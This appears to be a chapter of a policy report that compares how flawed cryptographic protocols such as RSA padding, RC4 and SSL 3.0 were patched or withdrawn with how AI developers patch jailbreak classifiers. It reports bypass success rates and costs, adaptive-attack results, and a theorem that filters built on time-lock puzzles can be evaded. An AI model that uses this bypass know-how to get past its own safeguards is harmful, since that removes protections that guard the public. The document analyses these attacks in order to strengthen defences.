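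Testers who work for neither the accuser nor the developer can still run the technique in private, but they need access to the system as it was when the report arrived. Researchers can recheck an old claim about the AES cipher at any time because the cipher has not changed since 2001. An AI developer, however, can change its safeguards overnight, and afterwards nobody can check whether the reported bypass worked. The developer should therefore preserve the disputed version of the model and its safeguards, along with its records of the sessions in which the bypass reportedly took place.

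A rerun would establish whether the bypass works and how reliably. To learn whether it matters, the testers would also have to measure how much it increases an attacker's capability, using tasks that the accuser and the developer accept before seeing the results. If either refuses a fair test that it could easily allow, that is some evidence against its position, as the NSA's refusal was in 2004. The same applies to a government that orders a withdrawal on secret evidence. It may have good reasons for secrecy, but the NSA's assurance about Dual_EC was also "secure, classified", and NIST had no way to check it.

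## When repairing a cryptographic system was not enough

Once experts agree that an attack is real, somebody still has to decide whether a repair will hold. Dual_EC would have been easy to replace, but more often the weakness is in software that millions of people use, and patching it looks much easier than replacing it. The designers of internet protocols fixed some weaknesses with a single patch, but patched others for decades before removing the weak part.

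How hard a cryptographic system is to repair depends partly on where the fault lies. An implementation fault is a mistake in one program, which its maker can correct with an update. A protocol fault is a mistake in the rules that programs follow when they communicate, so a program that follows them perfectly can still be vulnerable. An algorithm fault is in the mathematics, so every correct implementation has it, and correcting it produces a different algorithm that is incompatible with existing software.

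Implementation faults are not always easier to patch than protocol faults. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson discovered Lucky 13, an attack on the web security protocol TLS. It exploited a flaw in the specification, yet they reported effective countermeasures. The longest series of failed repairs in TLS, by contrast, involved what looked like ordinary programming mistakes.

### RSA encryption with PKCS#1 v1.5 padding

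RSA encrypts a number *m* as *c* = *m*ᵉ mod *N*, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Messages are usually much shorter than *N*, so the sender pads them. Under a standard called PKCS#1 v1.5, the padded message starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 0, and the message itself. On the early web, the message was a secret from which the browser and the server derived their keys. If the decrypted result did not have this format, the server returned an error.

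In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that these errors were enough to decrypt a recorded message. The attacker multiplies the recorded *c* by *s*ᵉ for some chosen number *s* and sends the result to the server. Because

*c* · *s*ᵉ mod *N* = (*ms*)ᵉ mod *N*,

the server decrypts it to *ms* mod *N*. The attacker never sees that number. But if the server does not return an error, it must begin with the bytes 0 and 2, which for a 1024-bit key means

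2*B* ≤ *ms* mod *N* < 3*B*, where *B* = 2¹⁰⁰⁸.

Each accepted message therefore narrows the range of possible values for *m*. Only about one random number in 65,536 has the right first two bytes, and some of those fail the other checks, so the first few acceptances take about a million requests. The attacker can then choose *s* so that each acceptance, which takes about 11 requests, halves the range until only one value is left. In Bleichenbacher's tests, the whole attack took 300,000 to 2 million requests.

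Version 2 of the standard, also from 1998, offered a different padding called OAEP that resists this attack, and Bleichenbacher recommended designs of that kind. But careful programming also seemed to work, since one of three servers a colleague checked leaked nothing. The designers of TLS kept the old padding and specified that servers should hide formatting errors by continuing with a random secret, so that the connection fails later, as it would after any wrong guess. When researchers found gaps in this countermeasure, the designers added more rules. In *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young call the resulting instructions "incredibly complex".

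In 2017 the three researchers tried minor variations of the 1998 attack on popular websites. Many servers no longer returned a distinct error message when the format was wrong, but they still behaved differently, for instance by letting the connection time out. The team found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, in products from at least seven vendors, and showed the attack worked by signing a message with Facebook's private key. They recommended disabling RSA encryption altogether. About 1% of connections at the internet company Cloudflare still used it.

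Bleichenbacher had also warned that a server might reveal the format through its response time. Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, tested this with better statistics and called the resulting attack Marvin. On ordinary computers, with 1024-bit keys, the attack took about four hours against one widely used Python library and about nine against another. The maintainers of both libraries had issued partial fixes, which Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* lists as "verified ineffective". In a third library, GnuTLS, the leak came from code that chose which debugging message to print, and a later fix was also incomplete.

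Mozilla had more success with its NSS library, but the patch only reduced the timing difference from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. The number of measurements needed to detect a difference in noisy data grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a leak 83 times smaller takes about 7,000 times as many. This makes the attack much harder but doesn't rule it out.

Each of these leaks was a correctable programming mistake, but Kario notes that more than 20 implementations had got the TLS countermeasure wrong. When so many experienced teams make the same mistake, it makes more sense to change the standard than to keep correcting the programs. TLS 1.3 removed RSA encryption in 2018, 20 years after Bleichenbacher's attack. Other formats still allow the old padding, including JSON Web Tokens, whose designers adopted it long after its problems were known.

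### BEAST and the move to RC4

BEAST, an attack that Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated in 2011, led to two repairs, one of which worked much better than the other. TLS 1.0 usually encrypted data with a method called cipher block chaining, or CBC, which mixes each block of text with the previous encrypted block:

*C*ᵢ = *E*(*P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁).

Here *P*ᵢ is a block of text, *C*ᵢ is its encrypted form and *E* is the cipher with its secret key. The symbol ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and combining with the same block twice cancels out. The flaw was that the first block of each new message was mixed with the last encrypted block of the previous message, which an eavesdropper had already seen.

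If *V* is that known block, an attacker can test a guess *G* at an earlier block *P*ᵢ by getting the victim's browser to encrypt *G* ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *V*. The browser mixes in *V* again, which cancels it, and sends *E*(*G* ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁). This equals *C*ᵢ only if the guess is right. With enough guesses, the attacker could recover a cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a user logged in to a website. Experts had known of the flaw for years and thought it impractical to exploit. TLS 1.1 had corrected it in 2006, but in 2011 few browsers supported that version.

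Most browser makers patched TLS 1.0 by sending the first byte of each message separately. The attacker can't predict the encrypted form of that piece, so they no longer know what the browser will mix into the rest of the message. TLS already allowed splitting messages this way, and most old servers could handle it.

Website operators couldn't patch their visitors' browsers, so they looked for a repair they could make on their servers. In *Mitigating the BEAST attack on TLS*, Ristic (2011) advised them to prefer RC4, an older cipher that does not chain blocks, as the only reliable defence. Cloudflare (2014) acknowledged giving the same advice in *Killing RC4 (softly)*. By March 2013, half of all TLS connections used RC4, according to *All Your Biases Belong To Us* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2015).

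That same month, five researchers announced much better attacks on RC4. The cipher generates a stream of random-looking bytes and combines them with the message, but some values turn up slightly too often at certain positions in the stream. If a browser sends the same cookie over many connections, an attacker can count the encrypted values at each position and work out the cookie. Royal Holloway, the University of London college where some of the team worked, said the attack needed about 2³⁰ connections to recover 220 bytes reliably, and 2²⁴ for certain bytes. The fault was in the algorithm itself, so any program that computed RC4 correctly produced the same uneven stream.

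Ristic had written in 2011 that there was little to no evidence against RC4 as TLS used it, although cryptographers had been publishing weaknesses in the cipher since at least 2001. The advice to use RC4 was reasonable as a stopgap against a demonstrated attack, but websites came to depend on the cipher and could not quickly replace it. Qualys' *RC4 in TLS is Broken* (2013) told operators of large public sites that "practically nothing" they could use instead was completely secure. Visitors with Apple's browser were still exposed to BEAST, and the newer AES-GCM method, which encrypts and authenticates data together, worked only in TLS 1.2.

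Six months later, Qualys stopped penalising sites that relied on browsers to protect users from BEAST. *Is BEAST Still a Threat?* (Qualys, 2013) explains that RC4's weakness affected everyone and had no remedy, while BEAST affected only some users and researchers expected their number to shrink. Apple enabled its BEAST patch that October.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the rules for internet protocols, prohibited RC4 in TLS in February 2015. In *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites*, Popov (2015) described the attacks as "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable". One needed 2²⁶ connections, which would take about eight days at 100 connections per second. Vanhoef and Piessens presented another attack on RC4 in TLS later that year. By July, only 13% of connections still used the cipher.

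### SSL 3.0 and POODLE

TLS 1.0 replaced SSL 3.0 in 1999, but 15 years later browsers still supported SSL 3.0 and fell back to it when a connection failed, because some faulty servers could not handle newer versions. An attacker on the network could therefore disrupt the first attempts until the browser tried SSL 3.0. This fallback endangered people even when their browser and server both supported a better version.

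In October 2014 three Google researchers published POODLE, an attack that used this fallback. SSL 3.0 fills the last block of a message with padding but does not specify what the padding contains, so the recipient cannot check it. The attacker replaces the padding with an encrypted block that contains part of a cookie. The server accepts the altered message about once in 256 attempts, and each acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie. Recovering a 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests, compared with tens of millions of connections for the RC4 attack.

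*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) states that there was "no reasonable workaround". This was a judgement about practicality, because splitting messages in a certain way would have blocked the attack. The Google engineer Adam Langley described this workaround in his blog post *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (ImperialViolet, 2014). But a similar patch for the earlier BEAST attack had been "very painful" to deploy, and Langley expected more compatibility problems. He chose to remove Chrome's fallback to SSL 3.0 within weeks and planned to remove SSL 3.0 entirely about three months later, although he knew that some websites would stop working.

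A patch would also have left the protocol's other problems in place. SSL 3.0's only alternative to CBC was RC4. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) explained that extensions had corrected several flaws in TLS, but SSL 3.0 did not support them. The IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 with that document in June 2015, eight months after POODLE.

### Signs that patching has failed

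These histories suggest some warning signs that an engineer, or an AI developer patching a classifier, could look for before spending decades on repairs. Almost all widely used software needs repeated fixes, so each sign needs checking against systems that people patched successfully.

One sign that repair is not enough is that each fix blocks a particular attack but leaves others of the same kind. Servers using PKCS#1 v1.5 that hid the error message for invalid padding still revealed the error through timeouts, and servers that gave identical responses to valid and invalid padding still revealed the difference through timing. The browser patch for BEAST, by contrast, removed the cause by splitting messages. When Qualys tested the attack in 2013, the hole in Java that the original attack had used to control the victim's browser was still open because its fix had been botched. BEAST failed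 anyway because Java also split its messages.

Whether a fix covers the whole class of attacks depends on how broadly one defines the class. The BEAST patch ended attacks based on predictable chaining, but CBC in TLS remained vulnerable to others. ImperialViolet traces Lucky 13 and POODLE to the same design mistake of authenticating each message before encrypting it instead of afterwards. Seen this way, the successful BEAST patch was one of several repairs to a method that TLS 1.3's designers eventually dropped. A count of past attacks is therefore a poor guide unless someone has worked out whether they have a common cause.

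Another sign is that attacks keep returning in more efficient forms. Bleichenbacher's attack needed about a million requests in 1998, and by 2012 researchers had reduced this to as few as 3,800. But a more efficient attack still fails against a system that leaks no information. Red Hat reports that two implementations of the old padding, BearSSL and BoringSSL, showed no leak in tests sensitive to timing differences of about half a nanosecond. More efficient attacks are a danger mainly when a patch has reduced a leak without closing it, as in NSS.

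Red Hat had verified only two implementations with RSA encryption as sound, BearSSL and BoringSSL, against a list of dozens with problems. Those two are the best argument against replacing the padding, because they show that careful programmers could make it safe. But a standard that so few can implement safely is a bad choice for general use, even if its specification has no flaw.

A third sign is that fixes create new weaknesses, and RC4 is the clearest example. TLS survived that mistake because it lets the two sides choose among several ciphers, so users could remove RC4 and keep the rest of the protocol. A harmful fix is a reason to abandon that fix, but it is a reason to withdraw the whole system only if the system has no sound option left, as was the case with SSL 3.0 by 2014.

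SSL 3.0 was also withdrawn without a series of failed patches for POODLE, because Langley and his colleagues did not try to patch it. They expected a patch to cause much of the same disruption as removal, and they had a better protocol ready, so waiting for signs that patching had failed would have made little sense.

### Having something to replace it with

Designers had published a better option before each of these withdrawals, and usually long before. OAEP dates from 1994 and joined the PKCS#1 standard in 1998. TLS 1.0 dates from 1999, and TLS 1.2, which made AES-GCM available, dates from 2008. But before an old method can be withdrawn, people also have to be using the replacement, or at least be able to use it. In September 2013 only about 18% of the servers that Qualys tracked supported TLS 1.2, so banning RC4 then would have pushed many connections back to methods that had their own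 problems. RSA encryption was much easier to give up in 2017, when nearly all connections at Cloudflare already used something else. How widely the replacement was supported and used influenced the date of withdrawal at least as much as the severity of the attack did.

A replacement can also share the old system's problems. Kario found that the leaks in NSS and another major library, OpenSSL, came partly from their general arithmetic code, which OAEP also uses. If an implementation of OAEP reveals whether the first byte is zero, an attack from 2001 needs only about 1,000 requests for a 1024-bit key, far fewer than Bleichenbacher's attack needs. Web servers had a safer option, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets the two sides agree on a secret without using RSA to encrypt it.

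Cisco told Böck and colleagues that it would not fix its ACE network devices, which it had discontinued years before 2017. The devices supported only RSA encryption, so their owners could either keep using a vulnerable device or stop using it for secure connections. As far as the researchers could tell, Cisco was still using the devices for its own website.

Even a good replacement leaves users exposed if it is the only one. In 2013 Qualys considered AES-GCM the only truly secure choice left in TLS and urged the protocol's designers to add others before anyone found a flaw in AES-GCM.

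## Whether patches to AI safeguards hold

The designers of TLS could give up RC4 and SSL 3.0 because better options already existed. An AI developer whose safeguard fails usually has to repair it, since nobody has built a replacement known to be strong. Repairs hold up fairly well against bypasses the developer has seen, but much less well against people who keep looking for new ones.

### How developers patch a safeguard

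Engineers can often patch a protocol by changing a rule that they can read and check, but a classifier learns from examples which requests and answers to block, so they patch it mainly by changing the examples. They collect conversations in which the bypass worked and write variations, so that the classifier learns to recognise more than one wording. They also add harmless requests that look similar, so that it learns to let those through, and then retrain it. Lowering the classifier's threshold for blocking is quicker but causes more false alarms.

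After developers patch a safeguard, they test it again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this step for a model that the company released in September. Its staff reran bypasses from earlier testing, tried systematic variations on them and ran automated searches for new ones. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost around $400,000 at $2 an hour.

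Fable 5's biology classifier shows how a wide margin can affect harmless requests. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a weapon maker abilities unavailable anywhere else. Even someone who wanted help understanding a blood test could get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

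Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August, two months after the launch. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

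The 85% figure is hard to interpret on its own. A classifier may cause fewer false alarms because it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because it blocks fewer requests overall. Anthropic said the new version still generally reacts to harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no figure for the harmful requests it misses.

In tests for OpenAI by SecureBio, an outside tester, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful and that SecureBio's requests are typical. Out of a million requests, Astra would then stop about 17 more harmful ones than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,200 for each additional harmful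 request stopped. That trade is worth making if the harmful answers could help start an epidemic, but not if they only repeat what is in a textbook.

Better training can improve both numbers at once. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had stronger cyber abilities, yet reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had caused at launch.

### Measuring strength in dollars and hours

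Most developers compare a new safeguard with their own previous one, so outsiders learn little about how it compares with other developers' safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI published the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which applies the same test to the leading models. The researchers broke known bypasses into 67 components and assembled 1,500 combinations, drawing 1,000 at random and having an experienced tester choose the other 500. They tried each combination on a few harmful requests, dropped the ones that failed and tested the rest on more. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal bypass if it produced substantive harmful help for at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

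| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per bypass found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

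FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return, so the result applies to the model with its retrained cyber classifier. The differences between models are too large to be explained by grading errors. In a sample that people had checked, the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful bypasses and counted 2% of the failures as successes.

The dollar figures are less solid. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) prices a cyber bypass for Grok 4.5 at $24, FAR.AI's average spending per bypass found. The full report also estimates what a careful attacker would pay to find one bypass and confirm that it is reliable, allowing for near-duplicates. By that method, a cyber bypass for Grok 4.5 costs $206, the most of any kind FAR.AI found for the model, and a chemical one costs $102. Both methods rank the four models in the same order.

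The figure for the two strongest models depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If a fraction *p* of all random combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The test therefore can't rule out that one random combination in 330 works, and FAR.AI's estimate of over $14,000 is roughly the cost of finding one at that rate. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the estimate would have doubled without any change in the models.

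The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts bypassed the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known technique. The newer system took them more than seven hours and required inventing a new technique. By then, AISI had found a universal bypass in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

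*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives more examples of how long safeguards take to bypass. A model that took about five hours to bypass for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called the measure "pretty rough" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI attributes the improvement in robustness to companies' spending on defences. Smarter models were only slightly harder to bypass, and general ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

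Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI tested the same model at the end of June and found none. OpenAI may have blocked AISI's bypass by then, but FAR.AI could also have missed it, because its test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated attack that generates universal bypasses for the best-defended systems. FAR.AI excluded that attack, among other methods, as too expensive to run at scale. A zero in FAR.AI's table therefore means that a model resists attacks that are cheap to run and don't adapt to its responses.

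### Old bypasses and new ones

Patches work well against attacks similar to those in their training data. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues tested how quickly developers could block new bypasses after seeing one example of each strategy. The best method, retraining a classifier that reads requests, cut the success rate more than 240-fold for bypasses of the same kind as the examples and more than 15-fold for less familiar ones.

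Later models fit this pattern. 0DIN, a company that collects bypasses from researchers, ran its catalogue against three Anthropic models in turn. In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, it reports that 130 bypasses worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is probably too low, because the withdrawal in June cut the testing short.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra look even better. The company collected requests that its attack programs had generated to get past earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. For cyber requests, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI chose requests that had worked on earlier models. Still, half of them came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had learned to do more than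 recognize attacks it was trained on. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that surround the model in normal use.

Attackers succeed far more often when they adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. When they tailored their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by a research group at the institute AI4I, reports a similar difference in newer models. The group tried four families of automated attack on the two models with 7,826 harmful requests, and both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

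OpenAI's own testing had similar results. None of the old cyber bypasses or systematic variations on them got Astra to produce a working exploit in the company's benchmark. The automated searches found new bypasses that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI patched those too. Its searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which made finding bypasses easier than it would be for outsiders. Four private firms with less access found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

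RSA encryption with the old padding went through a similar series of partial fixes, though a classifier can learn to block variations its developer has never seen. Davies still expects the contest to continue. In two years of testing, his team had answered every improvement in the defences with a more sophisticated attack.

Some bypasses last because nobody patches them. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct harmful request, but *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a bypass posted on social media for the previous version, V3.2, worked on V4-Pro unchanged. It succeeded 100% of the time and took about 15 minutes to apply. FAR.AI emphasises that nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded. But the testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company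 could have added a classifier to block a bypass that was already public. The result is therefore evidence of neglect, and little evidence of how long a serious patch would last.

A developer may also patch one area and neglect the rest. FAR.AI's expert combinations included ten universal bypasses for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal bypasses as Grok 4.3, or more.

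### What the theory of filtering rules out

Some of these failures may be unavoidable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient filter can reliably pick out the harmful requests. The main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computing. One such puzzle, from 1996, uses the same kind of number *N* as RSA. To solve it, one has to calculate

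*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*

by squaring *x*, squaring the result, and so on, *t* times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut. They know the prime factors of *N* and therefore φ(*N*), so they can replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by φ(*N*) and finish almost at once.

Suppose somebody locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in innocent-looking text. A model that computes for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that has to decide much sooner can't solve it, so it can't tell the text from an innocent one. Blocking both would also turn away innocent users. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a source of harmful requests and a model that follows them such that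 no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. This is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would need safeguards of its own. Finally, it assumes that the filter works without access to the model's internal calculations.

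The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns a specially constructed model. It proves that such models can exist, not that Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may seem contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Dobbertin's attack on a component of MD5 also supports their argument, but the biclique attack on AES does not, because it remains impractical. The theorem is best understood as a reason to distrust anyone who guarantees that a filter will catch everything. It does not estimate how hard it would be to bypass an actual model's safeguards.

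A filter that reads the model's answers instead of the requests avoids part of the problem, because it can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent without understanding the disguised request that produced it. Ball and colleagues' second theorem, which is about filtering answers, holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model, but it applies only where harm is difficult to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Most answers that developers try to block are easier to judge, provided the model gives them in readable form.

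The 2025 proofs also do not rule out safeguards inside the model. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If that activity suggests harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check examines it. FAR.AI recommends such monitors because they use the model's own representation of what it is producing. Identity checks and account bans also fall outside the theorems, because they do not depend on recognising harmful text. This does not guarantee that any of these measures work.

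### Nothing stronger to switch to

Nobody has proved that AES or SHA-2 is secure either. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried for decades to break the same fixed designs and failed. They can also add a large security margin with little extra computation by lengthening the key.

AI developers lack two advantages that cipher designers have. They retrain their safeguards every few months, so a safeguard rarely faces years of public attack in one form. They also have no equivalent of a longer key. A wider safety margin makes bypasses harder to find, but it causes more false alarms for honest users. OpenAI's system card says some universal bypasses probably exist for any model based on deep learning. Even the highest cost of a bypass in FAR.AI's test, over $14,000, would be alarming for a cipher, since EFF discredited DES with a machine that cost nearly 18 times as much.

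The comparison with cryptography works better for weakly defended models. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against each class. Those companies read the model's hidden reasoning, filter both requests and answers, and monitor the model's internal activity. The companies behind Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore have something better to adopt, as websites that used RC4 did, though the best-defended systems took more than a year to build. Anthropic and OpenAI have no better-defended system to copy. When their classifiers block a request, users usually get a refusal or a less capable model instead, so the added safety takes away some of the ability they wanted.

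### Why patching can still reduce harm

Patching can be worthwhile even if attackers will always find another bypass, because many kinds of serious misuse take sustained help. It would be futile if a single success were all an attacker needed. In its plans for biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored advice over many steps.

Suppose a patched classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time, about the rate that Anthropic reported for its June repair, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, since

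1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

But someone who needs 50 answers would have to make about 5,000 attempts. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, they would need roughly 500 accounts, and the activity would be hard to hide. If the attacker finds a variation that works nearly every time, they need far fewer attempts and accounts, so a universal bypass is much more dangerous than one that works only occasionally.

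A patch also stops attackers who can only copy published techniques. Anybody who reads the right forum can misuse a model when a public technique works in 10 minutes. If AISI's specialists need seven hours and a new idea to get past the safeguards, most people cannot do it, though a determined group with money still can. Whoever finds a new bypass may post it online, so the protection lasts only if the company responds quickly.

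How long each bypass works matters even if people keep finding new ones. If people discover six universal bypasses a year, one after another, and the developer takes 30 days to block each, attackers have a working bypass for about half the year. If the developer takes one day, they have one for six days. OpenAI has a 24-hour rapid-response programme for blocking bypasses. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI also deployed fixes within one business day for a related kind of problem, flaws that let the US government's testers take over ChatGPT Agent.

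A developer can respond this fast only to bypasses it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports bypasses, so he has experience of the problem and an interest in solving it. A criminal or an intelligence agency would not report a bypass, so monitoring is the developer's main chance of discovering it.

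How much a quick patch helps depends on the kind of harm. An attacker who uses a model to break into networks needs it to keep working, so a patch interrupts them. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can save the answers on the first day, and a later patch won't remove those copies. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to accept false alarms in biology, where they have to stop a bypass before anyone uses it, than in areas where they can rely more on detecting and patching bypasses.

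FAR.AI warns that attackers stopped by one company's safeguards may also try another company's model, so a patch to the strongest model mainly keeps them from abilities that weaker models lack. This protection is temporary because those abilities become cheaper to reproduce. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix vulnerable systems and governments can prepare. In cybersecurity, AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

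## What a bypass gives attackers that they did not already have

If downloadable models catch up with the leading ones within four to seven months, a bypass of a leading model is valuable to attackers mainly for its capability gain, meaning the help they cannot yet get elsewhere. Testers estimate this gain by comparing what an attacker can do with the bypassed model with what the same attacker could do with the best alternative, such as a vulnerability scanner, a public collection of exploits or a weaker model.

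Patching or withdrawing a model takes away only what the bypass added to attackers' existing resources, which is why the comparison matters. That addition depends on the attacker, since a beginner gains from advice that an expert does not need.

### The draft severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which rates bypasses related to cyberattacks from level 0, "informational", to level 4, "critical". The grader scores each bypass on four axes:

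- Capability gain is how far one successful use of the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful part.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
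- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets the full score if it is already public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is at level 4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is at level 0.

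A score of 0 for capability gain ends the grading at level 0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Above 0, the other three axes can outweigh capability gain. If all four run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a bypass with a slight gain that is broad, easy and public would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives experts a severe new ability, but only for one vulnerability and only with great skill and a secret technique, would score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. That order makes sense for deciding which bypass to patch first, but it is a poor guide to withdrawal, because an intelligence agency can supply the skill and may find the technique for itself.

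Graders can correct for this by raising the level. The draft lists an exceptionally dangerous output, the lack of any quick fix, and a bypass that becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed problems as reasons to do so, and it allows others. Graders may not go below the initial level. This stops a company from lowering the level after a high total, but the company can still give low scores on the axes in the first place.

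Anthropic illustrates the moving comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a bypassed model had found the flaw that month, and no other tool could have, the bypass would have been severe. If a bypassed model finds it today, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Computers that still run the vulnerable software are no safer than they were in 2021, but the bypass no longer adds to the danger.

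The draft does not name a level at which a developer must withdraw a model, and Anthropic appears not to have published a later version by early December 2026. In its post on the return of Fable 5, the company promised only that for the most severe class it would begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately after confirming the severity. Its example of that class was a bypass attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A temporary shutdown might count as a mitigation, but the company did not say so. A government and a company could therefore agree that a bypass is at level 4 and still disagree about whether to switch the model off.

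The older scale that inspired the draft, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), had a similar problem. It rates software flaws from 0 to 10, but the ratings did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer was exposed to the internet. For years, US federal agencies had to fix flaws by deadlines based on these scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced this system with one that considers more than severity. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random.

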